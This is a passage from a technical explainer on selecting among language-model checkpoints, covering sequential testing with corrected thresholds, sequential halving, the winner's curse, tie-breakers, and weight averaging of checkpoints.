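The threshold in step 3 has to allow for repeated looks and several rivals. With five candidates and four batches, the best checkpoint could be wrongly dropped in favour of any of four rivals at any of four looks. Dividing 0.05 by 16 gives a one-sided threshold of 0.003, or 2.73 standard errors. Suppose the evaluation then goes as follows, with all distances in points behind A:

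| Questions so far | Distance needed to drop | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 (dropped) |
| 2,000 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 (dropped) | – |
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 (dropped) | – | – |
| 4,000 | 1.3 | 0.9 | – | – | – |

This takes 14,000 answers instead of 20,000. The developers still can't claim that A is better than B, but they can be 95 percent confident that A's true score is at most 0.4 points (1.3 minus 0.9) below the best checkpoint's. If their margin is half a point, they can stop and keep A.

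When the total budget is fixed, a simpler method is sequential halving, which divides the budget equally among rounds and drops the lower-scoring half of the candidates after each one. With eight checkpoints and a budget of 12,000 answers, the first round would give all eight the same 500 questions, the second would give the best four 1,000 new ones, and the third would give the last two 2,000 more. Each finalist would have answered 3,500 questions, compared with 1,500 if all eight had shared the budget equally. However, the best checkpoint could be dropped in the first round if it has bad luck on those 500 questions.

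Neither method resolves near ties with little testing. Arviv and colleagues found that comparing a close pair may take the whole benchmark unless the test can also stop once it finds the two equivalent. Developers should therefore stop testing when the possible loss from choosing the wrong checkpoint is small, even if they don't yet know which one is best.

The judge-model procedure of Xu and colleagues directs effort similarly, sending only doubtful decisions to its later stages. This reduces the amount of judging, but the procedure provides no guarantee like the one above because it doesn't correct for the number of candidates or the number of times the results are checked.

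### Keeping the last checkpoint or the current one

Developers who decide before the evaluation to keep the last checkpoint can report its score without correcting for the winner's curse, and Chang and colleagues found no clear gain from choosing by accuracy instead. The main danger is that the run has collapsed by the end, which a small test can detect. About 160 questions are enough to detect a 10-point fall with 80 percent power, even if only one of the two checkpoints being compared is correct on 20.5 percent of questions.

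Months of use may have revealed the current checkpoint's weaknesses, and users may have adapted their prompts to it. These are good reasons to require a larger lead before replacing it. They don't apply if both checkpoints are new and one is "current" only because somebody tested it first. In that case, keeping it when the other scores higher gives up some expected accuracy without any benefit in return.

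### Breaking the tie on something else

Cost is the easiest tie-breaker because the developers can usually measure it accurately. Checkpoints from one run have the same number of weights, so they cost the same per token, but one may write longer answers. If B's answers are 20 percent shorter than A's, the developers can weigh that saving against the 0.26 points of accuracy they expect to lose.

Developers could also compare the candidates under changed conditions, such as misspelled questions or unfamiliar subjects. D'Amour and colleagues argued for such tests in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained groups of models that differed only in their random seeds. Image classifiers with almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs differed much more on distorted ones, and they found similar problems in medical and language models.

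The reason is that training data often don't determine which of several clues a model should use. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a model can recognise cows by their shape or by the grass. Both methods work on similar photographs, but only shape works when the cow is on a beach. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so they will probably differ less than the separately trained models in that study. Checkpoints from different runs are more like those models.

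A second test is also subject to the winner's curse. Suppose the developers give A, B and C 200 questions under changed conditions, again with 9.2 percent discordance. The unshared noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so if the three are equally good, the highest score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. The result should count for more if the checkpoints' true scores differ more. About 80 percent of the winner's lead over the average is real if the true scores under changed conditions have a standard deviation of 3 points, but only about 10 percent is real if the standard deviation is half a point.

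As with benchmark weights, the developers should choose the tie-breaker before they see its results.

### Averaging the weights

Developers can also combine the candidates into a new model by averaging their weights. *Extra-Merge* (2026) gives the general form for checkpoints from one run:

averaged weights = *w*₁ × checkpoint 1 + *w*₂ × checkpoint 2 + …,

where the multipliers add up to 1. The result is the same size as each original and costs no more to run.

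A simple model shows why this can help. Suppose a model has one weight, *θ*, and its loss is a bowl-shaped curve, ½*h*(*θ* − *θ*\*)², with its lowest point at *θ*\*. For two checkpoints with weights *a* and *b*,

loss of the average = average of the two losses − *h*(*a* − *b*)²/8.

The average may be better than both checkpoints if they lie on opposite sides of the lowest point; otherwise, its loss is between theirs. Averaging does little for near-identical checkpoints because the benefit depends on the square of the distance between them. Real models have billions of weights and the bowl is only an approximation, but *QAM* (2026) cites work that uses the same kind of curve to explain averaging during pretraining.

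Averaging also imitates a falling learning rate, a connection that *WSM* (2025) develops. Suppose a run starts from one checkpoint, makes update *u*₁ to reach a second and update *u*₂ to reach a third. The equal average of the three is

starting checkpoint + ⅔*u*₁ + ⅓*u*₂.

The later update counts for less, as it would if the learning rate had fallen. The match is approximate, because a run with a lower learning rate would have calculated its later updates from different weights.

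This makes averaging most useful while the learning rate is still high. *Nemotron 3 Super* used it to estimate how good the model would be after a decay, avoiding separate decay runs that would have taken roughly 16 percent of the pretraining compute. At each point the paper tried averages over the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens and kept the best, so a small part of the reported gain is probably due to selection. Averaging added almost nothing after the full decay, but the paper still chose an average over 500 billion tokens as the final base model.

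The released base model described in *A.X K2 Technical Report* is also an average, combining the last six checkpoints with more weight on the recent ones. According to the report, such averages were consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in the averaging window. But Droste and colleagues found no clear advantage from averaging and kept a single checkpoint for Soofi S. Averaging after the learning rate has fallen is therefore worth trying, but it may not improve the model.

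There is also no agreement on how to weight the checkpoints in an average. *Extra-Merge* compared equal weights with an exponential average, in which each checkpoint counts for a fixed fraction less than the next newer one. Equal weights gave the lowest and steadiest validation loss. If the model is still improving, however, equal weights over a long window can make the average worse by including older, weaker checkpoints. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) therefore also tests averages of only the latest checkpoints, to smooth out fluctuations without bringing back outdated parameters.

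After pretraining, the candidates' training history matters more. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that versions of a model that share a stretch of training can usually be merged with negligible loss, while models from different starting points need their neurons matched first. Suppose one model uses neuron 1 to detect names and neuron 2 to detect dates, and another does the reverse. Both models work, but averaging them makes each neuron respond weakly to both names and dates, so the distinction is lost.

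Neighbouring checkpoints from reinforcement learning have mostly identical 16-bit weights, so an average stored in that format may round back to one of the originals. Developers who want to average them should use the 32-bit copies. Even then, the bowl formula suggests that averaging checkpoints only a few steps apart has a small effect.

An average of A and B is a new candidate whose score is not the average of theirs, so the developers have to run it on the same questions and compare it with A question by question. They also need to check it against every fixed limit, because an average of two checkpoints that each refuse harmful requests may not refuse them as reliably. If they try eight averages alongside A and B, the highest of the ten scores on 1,000 questions could be up to about 1.0 point too high by luck alone, though less if the averages give nearly the same answers. Deciding on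 one average in advance avoids most of this error, and testing the model they keep on a held-out set gives an unbiased score.
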